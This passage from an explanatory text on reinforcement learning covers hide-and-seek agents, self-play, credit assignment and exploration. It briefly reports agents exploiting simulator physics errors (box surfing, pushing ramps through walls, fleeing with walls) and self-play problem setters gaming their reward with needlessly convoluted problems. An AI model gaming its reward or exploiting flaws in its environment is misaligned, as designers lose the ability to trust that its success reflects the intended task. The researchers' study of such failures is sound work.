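Some of the behaviour relied on errors in the simulated world. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, report that the arena originally had no boundary. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away from the seekers forever, holding it between them. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. But OpenAI's original caption, as Packt Hub reproduces it, says that without a penalty for leaving the area, hiders learn "in rare cases" to run endlessly with a box. The two accounts may describe different versions of the game.

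The designers responded by adding outer walls and the ten-point penalty. The penalty doesn't reward agents for building shelters, but it has some indirect effect on shelter building because it removes an easier way to hide.

The hiders also found that they could remove a ramp from the game by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall. The seekers found that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In each case, the agents got more of what the reward was meant to measure. As with box surfing, whether this counts as reward hacking depends on whether the designers cared about realistic physics.

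Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of the six emergent strategies, but they also list it among the unwanted behaviours that better environments should prevent. Excluding box surfing also excludes its counter-strategy, which leaves four strategies that would make sense with realistic physics.

Other surprising strategies did not depend on an error. In one variant, the seekers earned three points for each food pellet they collected, and the hiders lost three. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time, while the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box without blocking its teammates' way out. Walling in the seekers protects the food at least as well as a fort does and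 needs far fewer boxes.

### Would the agents have used the boxes without opponents?

The main alternative to competition is to reward agents for novelty. Baker and colleagues trained agents with a bonus that shrinks the more often an agent has been in a given state. When the state included only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved about a lot and kept moving boxes. When it included everything an agent can observe, they moved the boxes much less. A novelty bonus designed for such complex observations did only slightly better.

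The comparison favours competition, though perhaps by less than it seems. Distance moved is a rough measure of meaningful behaviour, and the novelty-seeking agents did handle boxes when someone had specified that box positions were what mattered. The competing agents didn't need that guidance, and they built structures that people recognise as shelters, whereas the novelty-seeking agents moved objects around without any obvious purpose.

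Baker and colleagues tested whether the hiders had learned to build, or only to win this game. They replaced the trained network's final layer and trained it further on five new tasks. They compared it with an untrained network and with one that had first trained on the novelty bonus.

| Task | What it involves | Effect of training on hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Remembering how many of six boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than training on novelty first |
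| Lock and return | Finding a box, locking it and returning to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Locking four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from blueprint | Putting boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Enclosing a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as an untrained network, but slightly slower learning |

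Hide-and-seek training thus helped on only three of the five tasks, and only slightly. The most awkward result was on the shelter task, where agents that had trained for hundreds of millions of episodes, many spent building shelters, learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents with no earlier training.

The test is not entirely fair to the hide-and-seek agents, because each agent works alone, builds around an object instead of around itself, and is rewarded for how many of 100 lines of sight to the cylinder it has blocked. But a second comparison supports the same conclusion. Baker and colleagues repeated the tests with networks saved at each stage of training. On the two building tasks, the network from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as the later ones. But on lock and return, performance rose with every stage, and the last network did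 20% better than the first. The agents seem to have been able to use the memory and navigation skills they gained from hide-and-seek in other tasks, but not their building skills.

Baker and colleagues' explanation is that the network's skills are "entangled" and therefore hard to reuse. Without further training, the agents' shelters still worked fairly well with up to six hiders and with up to four ramps or extra boxes, and the hiders' reward declined only gradually, so the agents had not memorised particular arenas. The policy can handle more hiders and objects, but not tasks that give the agents a different reason to build. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, raised this distinction when he asked Quanta Magazine whether such work was meant to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them an animal's ability to solve new problems.

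### Earlier cases of competition

Baker and colleagues place hide-and-seek in a long line of experiments. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures in a simulated three-dimensional world, where competition shaped their bodies and behaviour. Bansal and colleagues (2018) trained simulated bodies against each other in games such as sumo wrestling. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) reached human-level play in a video game version of capture the flag, but they trained a population of agents and evolved extra rewards to guide them. The hide-and-seek agents learned without either, which makes them a stronger demonstration of what a simple reward can do.

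Board games have an even simpler reward, which depends only on the result. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, developed over 40 days of self-play. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study. This is better evidence of lasting novelty than box surfing, because the rules of Go contain no errors to exploit and human experts have adopted the new sequences.

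Agents can also learn such tactics against opponents that do not learn. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained cooperating agents to win small battles against non-learning enemies in a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The only goal was to bring the enemies' total health to zero. The agents learned to concentrate their fire on one target and to "kite", or retreat from an enemy while shooting at it. They tried several distinct strategies before their first win. In four of the five main battle settings, standard algorithms with a reward for winning never won. A different way of learning from failed attempts helped the goal-reaching agents.

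### Does competition still yield new strategies?

In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with a pretrained model in place of an untrained network. One hider prepares the arena, then hands over to one seeker. Both see the world through generated camera images and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews what it saw and did and writes lessons for the next round into a "playbook", while the model's weights stay fixed.

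The hiders built a shelter by the fourth round, within about 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp to cross walls by the tenth, within about 50. The 2019 agents had needed about 25 million and 100 million games. Chi and colleagues warn against using the ratio of these numbers to compare efficiency, because their model had already learned what walls and ramps are for. Its training data may well have included descriptions of the original experiment, too. The result comes from one recorded run, and both strategies were already known. It shows that a capable model can work out the physical details of an idea from a few dozen games, which is different from discovering the idea through reward alone.

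Other groups train language models by self-play. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game against themselves, and rewarded only the final result. One four-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training had included no such problems.

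Liu and colleagues also argue that it matters to train against opponents that are also learning. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off. The self-play model won between 50% and 52% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the challenge kept growing. But a model that had stopped improving would also win about half of these games, so the figure can't show progress. Baker and colleagues had warned of this ambiguity. The better evidence is that the self-play model did better on the reasoning tests than the models trained against fixed opponents.

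The models learned habits of reasoning, such as working through cases one at a time or calculating the expected value of a bet. Late in training, expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game transcripts that the researchers classified with another language model. These habits are useful and the reward did not specify them, but textbooks on games teach them. The games are also so small that people already know most of what there is to learn about them.

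Adding more games has so far changed this only a little. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new two-player games, checked them automatically and added them to the three from SPIRAL. Training a four-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model's play raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then added only 2.4 points, bringing the average to 64.9%, so most of the gain came from imitating the stronger model. Like Liu and colleagues, they measured reasoning scores, so it is still unknown whether the models found any new strategies in the games.

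Another form of self-play has no game. One copy of the model sets problems and another solves them, and the setter typically earns its reward for problems of suitable difficulty. This resembles an autocurriculum, but the setter can earn its reward with problems that are merely convoluted. In hide-and-seek, a seeker can make the hiders' task harder only by actually seeing them, which the simulator checks.

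*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that in long training runs the setter drifts towards artificially complex problems that teach the solver nothing, and progress stops. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the problems differ in wording but keep requiring the same underlying skills. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which applies the method to using software tools, smaller models often stopped improving after a few rounds, while larger ones improved more slowly but for longer. Most of these experiments use small models, so the plateaus may be weaker evidence about the strongest current models.

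The remedies control which problems enter training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of the reward with that of a strict filter on new problems. Training stayed stable with the filter under every reward tested, even one that measured only whether the solver's answers agreed with each other, but collapsed under all of them without it. Bailey and colleagues instead gave the model a third role, a guide that scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a set of unsolved target problems. After 200 rounds of proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, their 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each.

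## How does a late reward strengthen the steps that led to it?

A hider that drags a box into place at the start of a game earns nothing for it until scoring begins, 96 steps later. Training has to use this late reward to make the early action more likely, even though the agent did many other things in between. Some algorithms do this by estimating future reward, some by strengthening whole sequences of actions, and some by practicing in a learned model of the game. Most of the agents described so far combine at least two of these methods.

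### Value moves back from the reward

The formula given earlier for the value of an action is a form of the *Bellman equation*. For an agent that always goes on to choose the best action, it reads

$$q_*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(S_{t+1},a')\right]$$

where the maximum runs over the actions $a'$ that the agent could take next. An unrewarded step thus takes its value from the best next action, which may take its own from the one after, and so on up to the action that earns the reward.

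The agent doesn't know these values at first, but it can improve each guess by comparing it with the following one. *Temporal-difference learning* does this after every step:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate, which includes the reward it just received, and its old one. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that the agent corrects.

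Suppose an agent repeatedly walks the same corridor to a reward of 10. All its guesses start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and, for simplicity, $\alpha$ is 1.

| Estimated value after | Prize on the next step | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk 2 | 10 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk 3 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Walk 4 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.80 | 9.70 |

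On the first walk, only the last state leads to anything better than zero. On the second, the value of the state before it rises because that state now leads to one worth 10. At this rate, a state 110 columns further along the table gets its first nonzero value on the 111th walk. A step size of 0.1 works better when there is randomness, but with it that state takes about 1,100 walks to reach half its true value.

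One shortcut is to store the walk and make the updates in reverse order, which carries the reward all the way back in one pass, as Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* Another is to add up *n* actual rewards before using an estimate, which moves value back *n* states at a time.

The second shortcut matters because errors accumulate when each estimate relies on the next. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a "combination lock", a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared learners that looked one step ahead with learners that looked 64 steps ahead. Neighbouring estimates agreed about equally well for both, but the one-step learner's values were much less accurate, and its errors grew with distance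 from the goal. Larger networks helped little or not at all. On four hard robot simulations, standard methods fell well short of full success even with a billion recorded steps, while looking several steps ahead often helped substantially.

### Is the shelter worth building?

Suppose it is dusk and the only reward in the game is a prize of 10 that lies 100 steps away. Without a shelter, the agent survives the night with probability 0.5. With one, it survives with probability 0.95, but building it delays the prize by 10 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two options are worth

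$$\text{no shelter: } 0.5 \times 10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 1.83$$

$$\text{shelter: } 0.95 \times 10 \times 0.99^{110} \approx 3.14$$

so an agent that maximises its discounted return builds the shelter. In general, building pays if $0.95\,\gamma^{110}$ is greater than $0.5\,\gamma^{100}$. That requires $\gamma^{10} > 0.5/0.95$, or a discount factor above about 0.938.

This comparison depends only on the ten-step delay and the two chances of survival, because the distance to the prize cancels out. But the distance does affect how easily an agent can learn the difference. At a discount factor of 0.94, the shelter is still better, but only by 0.0105 to 0.0103. A misplaced reward of 0.1 would outweigh both values.

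The discount factor also limits how much work the agent will put into its safety. At 0.99, a shelter is worth building only if it takes at most 63 steps. If the agent could survive in the open with probability 0.9, it would not build even the ten-step shelter, although building would raise its undiscounted return from 9 to 9.5. The reward includes no term for shelters in any of these cases, and whether the agent builds one depends on both the reward and the horizon.

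With temporal-difference learning, the agent doesn't have to reach the prize every time to learn this. Value spreads back from the prize to the morning before it, which the agent may reach with or without a shelter. Once the morning has a value, the agent learns something about the wall from each night, even if it doesn't find the prize the next day.

### Strengthening whole sequences

*Policy-gradient methods* change the policy directly. The agent plays an episode, and training then adjusts the probability of each action according to the return that followed. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, write the update as

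$$\Delta\theta = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t;\theta)\,\mathcal{R}_t$$

$\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, $\pi$ for the policy, $h_t$ for the agent's internal summary of what it has observed so far, and $\mathcal{R}_t$ for the return from step *t* onwards. The gradient gives the direction to change the network to make action $a_t$ more likely, and the return determines the size of the change. Most versions first subtract the return that the agent expected, so actions followed by a better return than expected become more likely and the others less likely. PPO, which was used to train the hide-and-seek agents, does this with a learned value function that estimates the expected return.

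Suppose that at dusk the agent currently builds the shelter half the time, so its expected return is about 2.49. There are four possible outcomes.

| Episode | How often | Discounted return | Difference from 2.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built, survived | 95% of nights with a shelter | 3.31 | +0.82 |
| Built, died | 5% of nights with a shelter | 0 | −2.49 |
| Did not build, survived | 50% of nights without | 3.66 | +1.17 |
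| Did not build, died | 50% of nights without | 0 | −2.49 |

The best single outcome comes from skipping the shelter and getting lucky, and when that happens, training strengthens skipping more than it ever strengthens building. Building is better only on average, at about +0.66 compared with −0.66 for skipping. An agent that learned from only a few nights could easily learn to skip the shelter.

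The same update also strengthens useless steps. If the agent turned in a circle before it built the wall and then survived, that turn becomes more likely too. Over many episodes this mostly averages out, because the agent also turns in circles before it dies. Discounting slightly discourages wasted steps, since each one reduces the discounted reward by about 1% at a discount factor of 0.99. Without discounting or a time limit, the reward may not discourage them at all.

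### Rehearsing in imagination

DreamerV2, the algorithm that produced the closed caves in Crafter, learns more from each night of actual play. It records what happened and trains a *world model* to predict what follows from each action, including the reward. It then starts from a recorded situation, lets the policy act inside the model, and improves the policy on these imagined sequences. The policy can therefore practice many times from one real dusk, sometimes with a wall and sometimes without, and averaging over these attempts reduces the effect of luck.

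Delay is still a problem when an agent learns from imagined sequences. Hafner cites the slow-ripening saplings as one reason Crafter is a hard test of credit assignment. The imagined sequences end long before a sapling ripens, so the agent has to rely on a learned value to estimate all later rewards, and that estimate can be wrong in the ways described above. The model can also be wrong. If it hasn't yet learned that zombies can't walk through stone, the agent will practice on imagined nights in which the wall gives no protection.

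### How noise hides a late reward

An agent has to detect the shelter's advantage in noisy returns. In the example, it would need about nine nights of each kind before the difference between the two averages was twice its standard error. If the agent also collected rewards unrelated to the shelter on its way to the prize, and these varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, it would need about 470 nights of each kind.

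Hung and colleagues derive the general relationship for a task in which a stretch of unrelated activity separates an action from its reward. Without discounting, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy update is roughly

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}\left[\sum_{t \in \text{delay}} r_t\right] C(\theta) + \mathrm{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no delay}]}$$

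where $C(\theta)$ doesn't depend on the rewards. A long delay is harmful largely because it leaves room for more unrelated reward, which increases the variance in the denominator.

Discounting reduces this noise by making distant rewards count for less, but it also weakens the signal from distant rewards the agent ought to pursue. A designer who lowers the discount factor only to make training more stable may therefore also make the later reward from building a shelter too small to justify the steps it takes.

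Hung and colleagues tested the effect of noise in a game with three phases. In the first, the agent can look for a coloured square in a two-room maze, but it earns nothing for finding it. It then collects apples for 30 seconds, or about 450 steps. Finally, it faces four coloured squares and earns a reward for choosing the one from the maze. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with a good memory and a discount factor close to 1 learned to look for the square. When each apple was worth one point, they learned more slowly. When each was worth five points, none of the conventional agents learned to look for it. The link between the square and its reward was the same in all three versions, so the apple rewards prevented the agents from learning it.

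The remedy in the same paper, *temporal value transport*, uses the agent's memory to skip the delay. When the agent strongly recalls an early moment to predict its return, the algorithm adds part of the current value to the reward at that moment. An agent facing the four squares recalls when it saw the right one, which immediately raises the value of looking for it. This agent learned the task even with five-point apples, and did so faster than the conventional agents had learned it with worthless ones. In another game, it learned to go around a room and touch all three objects to find out which would be valuable later, while a conventional agent touched about one.

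The method is a heuristic, and it can credit the wrong step when the agent recalls an irrelevant memory. On a set of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with the method as without it, though slightly worse on one.

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) redistributed the reward across an episode's steps. They proved that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay, and that averaging whole returns can add variance to exponentially many estimates. Their algorithm trains a network to predict an episode's final return from what has happened so far, and gives each step a reward equal to the change in that prediction.

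In the shelter example, without discounting and with an agent that builds half the time, the expected return at dusk is 7.25. Building the shelter raises it to 9.5, so the algorithm immediately credits that step with 2.25. Surviving the night adds 0.5, and collecting the prize adds nothing because the agent was already certain to get it. If the agent doesn't build, it immediately loses 2.25, then gains 5 if it survives the night or loses 5 if it doesn't. The total for the episode stays the same, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies therefore don't change.

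On three small tasks designed to have long delays, RUDDER learned faster than every method it was compared with, and its lead grew with the delay. Its advantage was more modest on 52 Atari video games, where its final score was higher than a PPO baseline's in 29 games and lower in 23. The gains were clearest in four games, including Bowling, that the researchers had picked for their delayed rewards. The researchers also warn that the prediction network struggles with very long episodes and may credit steps that did nothing.

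### Remembering is a separate problem

An agent can remember an early event perfectly and still fail to credit its own early action for a later reward. In an easier version of Hung and colleagues' coloured-square task, for example, the agent starts out facing the square and so doesn't have to look for it. An agent with a good memory learned this version with a discount factor of only 0.96, which shrinks a reward 450 steps away to about a hundred-millionth of its full value. The agent only had to remember the colour, because the choice that depended on it came just before the reward.

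Ni and colleagues measure the distinction with two lengths. A task's *memory length* is, roughly, how far back an agent must remember to act well. Its *credit assignment length* is how many steps of future reward one must add up before the best action has the highest total. For the shelter this is just over 110 steps. An agent that counted only the next 105 would include the prize it could win without building but not the one it could win by building, so it would sleep in the open.

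They then built two mazes that differ by a single step. In both, the agent walks down a long corridor and at the end must turn towards the goal, but only a clue near the start shows which way to turn. In the passive version, the agent starts at the clue. In the active version, the agent starts one step ahead of the clue and must first step backwards to see it, which brings no benefit until the last step of the episode. Small penalties for falling behind keep the rest of the task easy.

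| | Passive maze: memory only | Active maze: memory and credit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Solved at every length up to 1,500 steps | Failed at 250 steps |
| LSTM | Began to fail at 250 steps | Failed at 250 steps |

An LSTM is a network that carries a running summary from step to step, while a transformer, the design behind most language models, can access earlier observations directly. The transformer had enough memory for the active maze and reached the end of the corridor, so its problem was assigning credit to the first step. Transformers did help with credit assignment at delays of around 100 steps, and a second layer helped further, but four layers were no better than two. Better memory therefore did not automatically solve credit assignment in these small networks, which trained for at most ten million steps. The experiments do not show what much larger models could do.

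Later comparisons broadly support this. In *RLBenchNet* (2025), the original Mamba, a newer kind of sequence network, did no better than random exploration on a hard memory task but did well on DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to get through a door. Its successor, Mamba-2, did well on both. So an agent can be good at assigning credit over moderate delays but bad at remembering, or the reverse. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) likewise treats lasting memory and long-range credit assignment as separate gaps.

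The term "credit assignment" can obscure the difference between learning to store information and learning to look for it. *Memo* (2025) attributes "more efficient credit assignment" to transformers because a training signal from a late step can reach early memories directly. In its maze test, a purely recurrent version was much less stable and never held a perfect score for three checkpoints in a row. But this concerns storage, and an agent could learn to store the right information without learning to go and look for it.

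### Credit over thousands of steps

Language models rewarded for a final result face the same problem over longer sequences. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it. Solving a hard math problem can take more than 30,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), and a task that uses tools can take hundreds of thousands. GRPO, a widely used training method, gives every token in an answer the same credit. If the model makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and the task fails, the dozens of correct actions that follow get the same penalty as the mistake.

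Zhang also examines when we can know which step deserved the credit. The reliable way to find out is to return to exactly the same state, take a different action and compare the average results. This is easy in a game if the simulator can restore a saved state, but it may be impossible on a live website. Zhang proves that if something outside the written record influenced both the action and the result, it may be impossible to tell from the record even whether the action helped or hurt.

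A newer approach uses a language model's general knowledge to identify the events that led to a reward. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read finished episodes and name the earlier events that explained the outcome. Their algorithm then moved the reward to those events without changing the total. They tested it in Crafter, combining the rewards for technology achievements into one sum given at the end of the episode. Without redistribution, PPO performed close to random play. The agent with redistributed rewards learned at every episode length tested, and at 1,000 steps it did about twice as well as one trained with an earlier method that also used a language model.

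The Crafter result is weaker than it looks because the algorithm traced the reward back by only one link in that test. In Corcoll and colleagues' example, one link leads from the final sum to the achievements that earned it, such as collecting stone. This largely restores the rewards that the experimenters had pooled. The table and the pickaxe, which the agent needs to collect stone, get credit only at the second link.

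The other game is a better test. The agent combines ingredients and earns a single reward for making a target item. Every method succeeded when this took two combinations in sequence, but only the explanation-based method succeeded when it took three, and it did nearly as well as a version that was given the true recipes. In both games, the language model probably already knew how such items fit together, so the results show how useful prior knowledge is for assigning credit, not that an agent could work out the connections from reward alone.

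Credit assignment also gets easier when the agent makes fewer decisions. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate agents that walk between coloured locations. A second network learned to steer the first by switching on behaviours that last many steps, such as "go to blue". The agent then had to visit a longer series of locations in a new order, with one reward at the end. It learned the task when it chose among these long behaviours. A version that chose again at every step also started with a high success rate but did not improve within a million episodes. Both versions reached the reward often enough to learn from it, which suggests that credit assignment was the obstacle.

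Ordinary fine-tuning of the imitating network failed at an earlier stage, because the network had only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the whole series by accident. There was almost never a reward to assign to the steps that led to it.

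## How does an agent find a long sequence before any reward arrives?

Credit assignment can begin only once the agent has earned a reward. If the first reward requires a long, exact sequence of actions, an agent that acts at random may never reach it, and a better rule for assigning credit won't help.

### The odds of finding a sequence by chance

Suppose an agent has 17 possible actions, as in Crafter, and earns a reward only if it takes one particular sequence of ten. An untrained policy that picks actions uniformly gets each step right with probability 1/17. On average, it finds the whole sequence once in

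$$17^{10} = 2{,}015{,}993{,}900{,}449$$

tries, or about 2 trillion. A simulator that ran a million tries a second would need 23 days. For a sequence of twenty actions, it would need about 130 billion years.

Now suppose the designer adds a reward after the fifth action. The agent finds the first half in about $17^5$ = 1,419,857 tries. If it then learns to repeat that half reliably, it can search for the second half from there in about as many tries. The total is about 2.8 million, roughly 700,000 times fewer than before. In general, if there are *A* actions and a sequence of *n* steps is divided into *m* equal parts, each with its own reward, the search takes about $m \cdot A^{n/m}$ tries.

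| Separately rewarded parts of a ten-step sequence | Average tries with 17 actions |
|---|---|
| 1 (reward only at the end) | about 2 trillion |
| 2 | about 2.8 million |
| 5 | 1,445 |
| 10 (reward at every step) | 170 |

These figures leave out the practice the agent needs to learn each part after finding it. They also overestimate the difficulty of tasks that the agent can complete in many ways. For example, random play earns the point for waking up in most Crafter episodes because many sequences of actions lead to it.

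The number of routes to a goal can matter more than the share of transitions that are rewarded. Molinghen and Lenaerts took their small map with 101 transitions, three of them rewarded, and disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the reward density from 3/101 to as much as 3/97. But a random explorer with 12 to 14 steps per episode reached the exit less often, because each disabled transition closed some of the routes to it.

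### Intermediate rewards in digital evolution

Evolution faces a similar search problem, and on a computer, experimenters can choose which intermediate steps selection favours. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did this in 2003 in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, using computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed. Populations often evolved the ability to perform complex logic functions, which required many instructions to work together. A later study, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, describes the experiment as a test of selection for intermediate steps on the many paths to one particularly complex function, EQUALS, which compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they agree.

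Complex functions evolved from simpler ones, provided that selection also favoured the simpler ones. The first programs to perform a complex function differed by only one or two mutations from parents that couldn't, as one would expect if selection for the simpler functions had already produced most of the necessary changes.

Lenski and colleagues also found that no particular intermediate stage was essential. This suggests that rewarding a range of simpler abilities may be enough when designers don't know the best route to a goal. However, selection keeps or discards whole programs, so it doesn't require assigning credit to individual instructions. The experiment therefore supports the argument about search, but it doesn't show how much practice a reinforcement learner would need.

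Often nobody has supplied intermediate rewards, and perhaps nobody knows what they should be. In hide-and-seek, the opposing team kept creating new tasks, but an agent without opponents needs some other incentive to try new things.

### Novelty bonuses

An *intrinsic reward* is a signal that the learning algorithm generates for itself. The most common kind pays the agent for novelty. In its simplest form, the algorithm counts visits to each state *s* and adds a bonus such as

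$$r_{\text{bonus}}(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits so far and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. An agent that sees images almost never sees exactly the same one twice, so counting doesn't work there. *Random network distillation* instead trains one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is small in familiar situations and large in new ones, and the agent receives the error as its bonus.

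Hafner tested two methods of this kind in Crafter without any of the game's rewards. Random network distillation had a Crafter score of 2.0%, and Plan2Explore, which directs the agent toward situations where several learned models predict different outcomes, scored 2.1%. Random play scored 1.6%, and PPO with the game's ordinary reward scored 4.6%.

These agents trained for only a million steps, so the scores don't show what novelty-seeking could achieve with more training. Crafter is also poorly suited to a novelty bonus. Every episode takes place in a new world, so an agent can keep finding unfamiliar arrangements of grass and trees without ever making a pickaxe, and the bonus gives it no reason to prefer discoveries that make further progress possible.

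A fading bonus can also cause trouble when a task has several parts. Molinghen and Lenaerts describe an example from Ocana and colleagues (2023), in which an agent must learn both to swim and to climb before it receives any reward. A bonus may get the agent to learn to swim, but it may have forgotten how by the time it has learned to climb.

### Commanding a single goal

Another approach is to give the agent the desired result as its goal in every episode. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) tested this with a simulated robot arm and a maze. In one task, the goal was an observation of a green block in the left-hand bin. The agent received no reward for approaching the block or picking it up, and had no easier goals to practise on.

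The method, *single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning*, trains a policy together with a *critic*, a network that evaluates actions. The critic represents the current state and action as a vector $\phi(s,a)$ and a possible future state as another vector $\psi(s_f)$. It scores how likely that future state is by taking the inner product of the two vectors.

To train the critic, the algorithm takes a state and action from the agent's stored experience, together with a state that really did come later in the same episode. It mixes this later state with others from elsewhere in the stored experience. The critic learns to give the real future a higher score than the others. With enough training, its score for a goal *g* approaches

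$$\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

which compares the chance of reaching *g* after this action with the chance of reaching it in general. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score. Failed episodes are useful because they still show which states follow from which actions.

The algorithm succeeded on all four tasks, although Liu and colleagues initially thought it should work poorly. Until the agent first reaches the goal, the critic has no examples of it, so its scores for that goal should be meaningless. The algorithm also contains no explicit instruction to explore.

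| Task | Random episodes, all failures | Episodes before the agent's first success (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Inserting a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Crossing a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

The robot learned a series of skills before it first succeeded. It began by moving its hand to different places, then nudged and slid the object, and finally learned to pick it up and carry it. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. Agents trained from different random seeds learned different methods. One pushed the block against the side of the bin and flicked it across, while another usually lifted it and gently dropped it.

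The single hard goal worked better than a set of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people, and better than a standard algorithm with a detailed reward for progress. That algorithm earned more reward as it trained, but it rarely reached the goal. Its failure may be due more to that particular reward and algorithm than to intermediate rewards in general.

Calling this learning "without rewards" needs some qualification, because in a task with a finite number of states, the agent's objective is equivalent to earning one point at each step spent in the goal state. The agent also has an observation of the goal before it gets there, whereas an ordinary learner has to reach the goal once to find out what earns the point.

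### Why can an unreached goal guide exploration?

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation based on how much a state $s$ resembles the goal $g$. They measure this by the inner product $\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$ of the critic's learned vectors, so a state far from the goal can still have a high inner product.

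Their first step assumes that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average vector of the states that follow. Up to a constant factor, the critic's score for the goal then becomes

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g) \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\right]$$

The right-hand side has the same form as a discounted return, with resemblance to the goal in place of reward. A policy that maximises the critic's score therefore moves the agent towards states that resemble the goal, even if the critic badly misestimates the chance of reaching it.

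The second step explains why the agent doesn't stay at the first such state. Before training, all states have nearly the same vector, so they all resemble the goal. The critic then has to learn which states follow which. A component shared by all the vectors doesn't help with this, and because Bastankhah and colleagues fix every vector's length at one, it leaves less room for the components that distinguish states. Training gradually removes the shared component from the states the agent has visited, so they resemble the goal less. Unvisited states keep it, so they become more attractive by comparison.

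Suppose there are two corridors, and every state in them starts with a resemblance of 0.9 to the goal. The agent explores the left corridor and doesn't find the goal. After more training, the left corridor's resemblance might fall to 0.2 while the right's stays near 0.9, so the agent goes right. If it finds the goal there, the goal becomes a real future state for every state along the successful path. Training then pulls those states' vectors towards the goal's, raising their resemblance, and the agent can follow the high-resemblance states back to the goal.

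Bastankhah and colleagues proved the second step under simplifying assumptions, including symmetrical starting vectors and a goal vector that doesn't change. The proof also relies on the vectors having a fixed length, which the original method didn't require. The experiments are therefore important evidence of whether the explanation holds in practice.

One set of experiments used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three positions without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers simplified the algorithm by storing one vector per state instead of using a neural network, and they told the agent where each move would lead. Before the agent first solved the puzzle, the vectors for the states it had visited most came to resemble the goal's vector less than those for other states did. After it had solved the puzzle, they resembled the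 goal's vector more. The pattern appeared with three, four and five disks.

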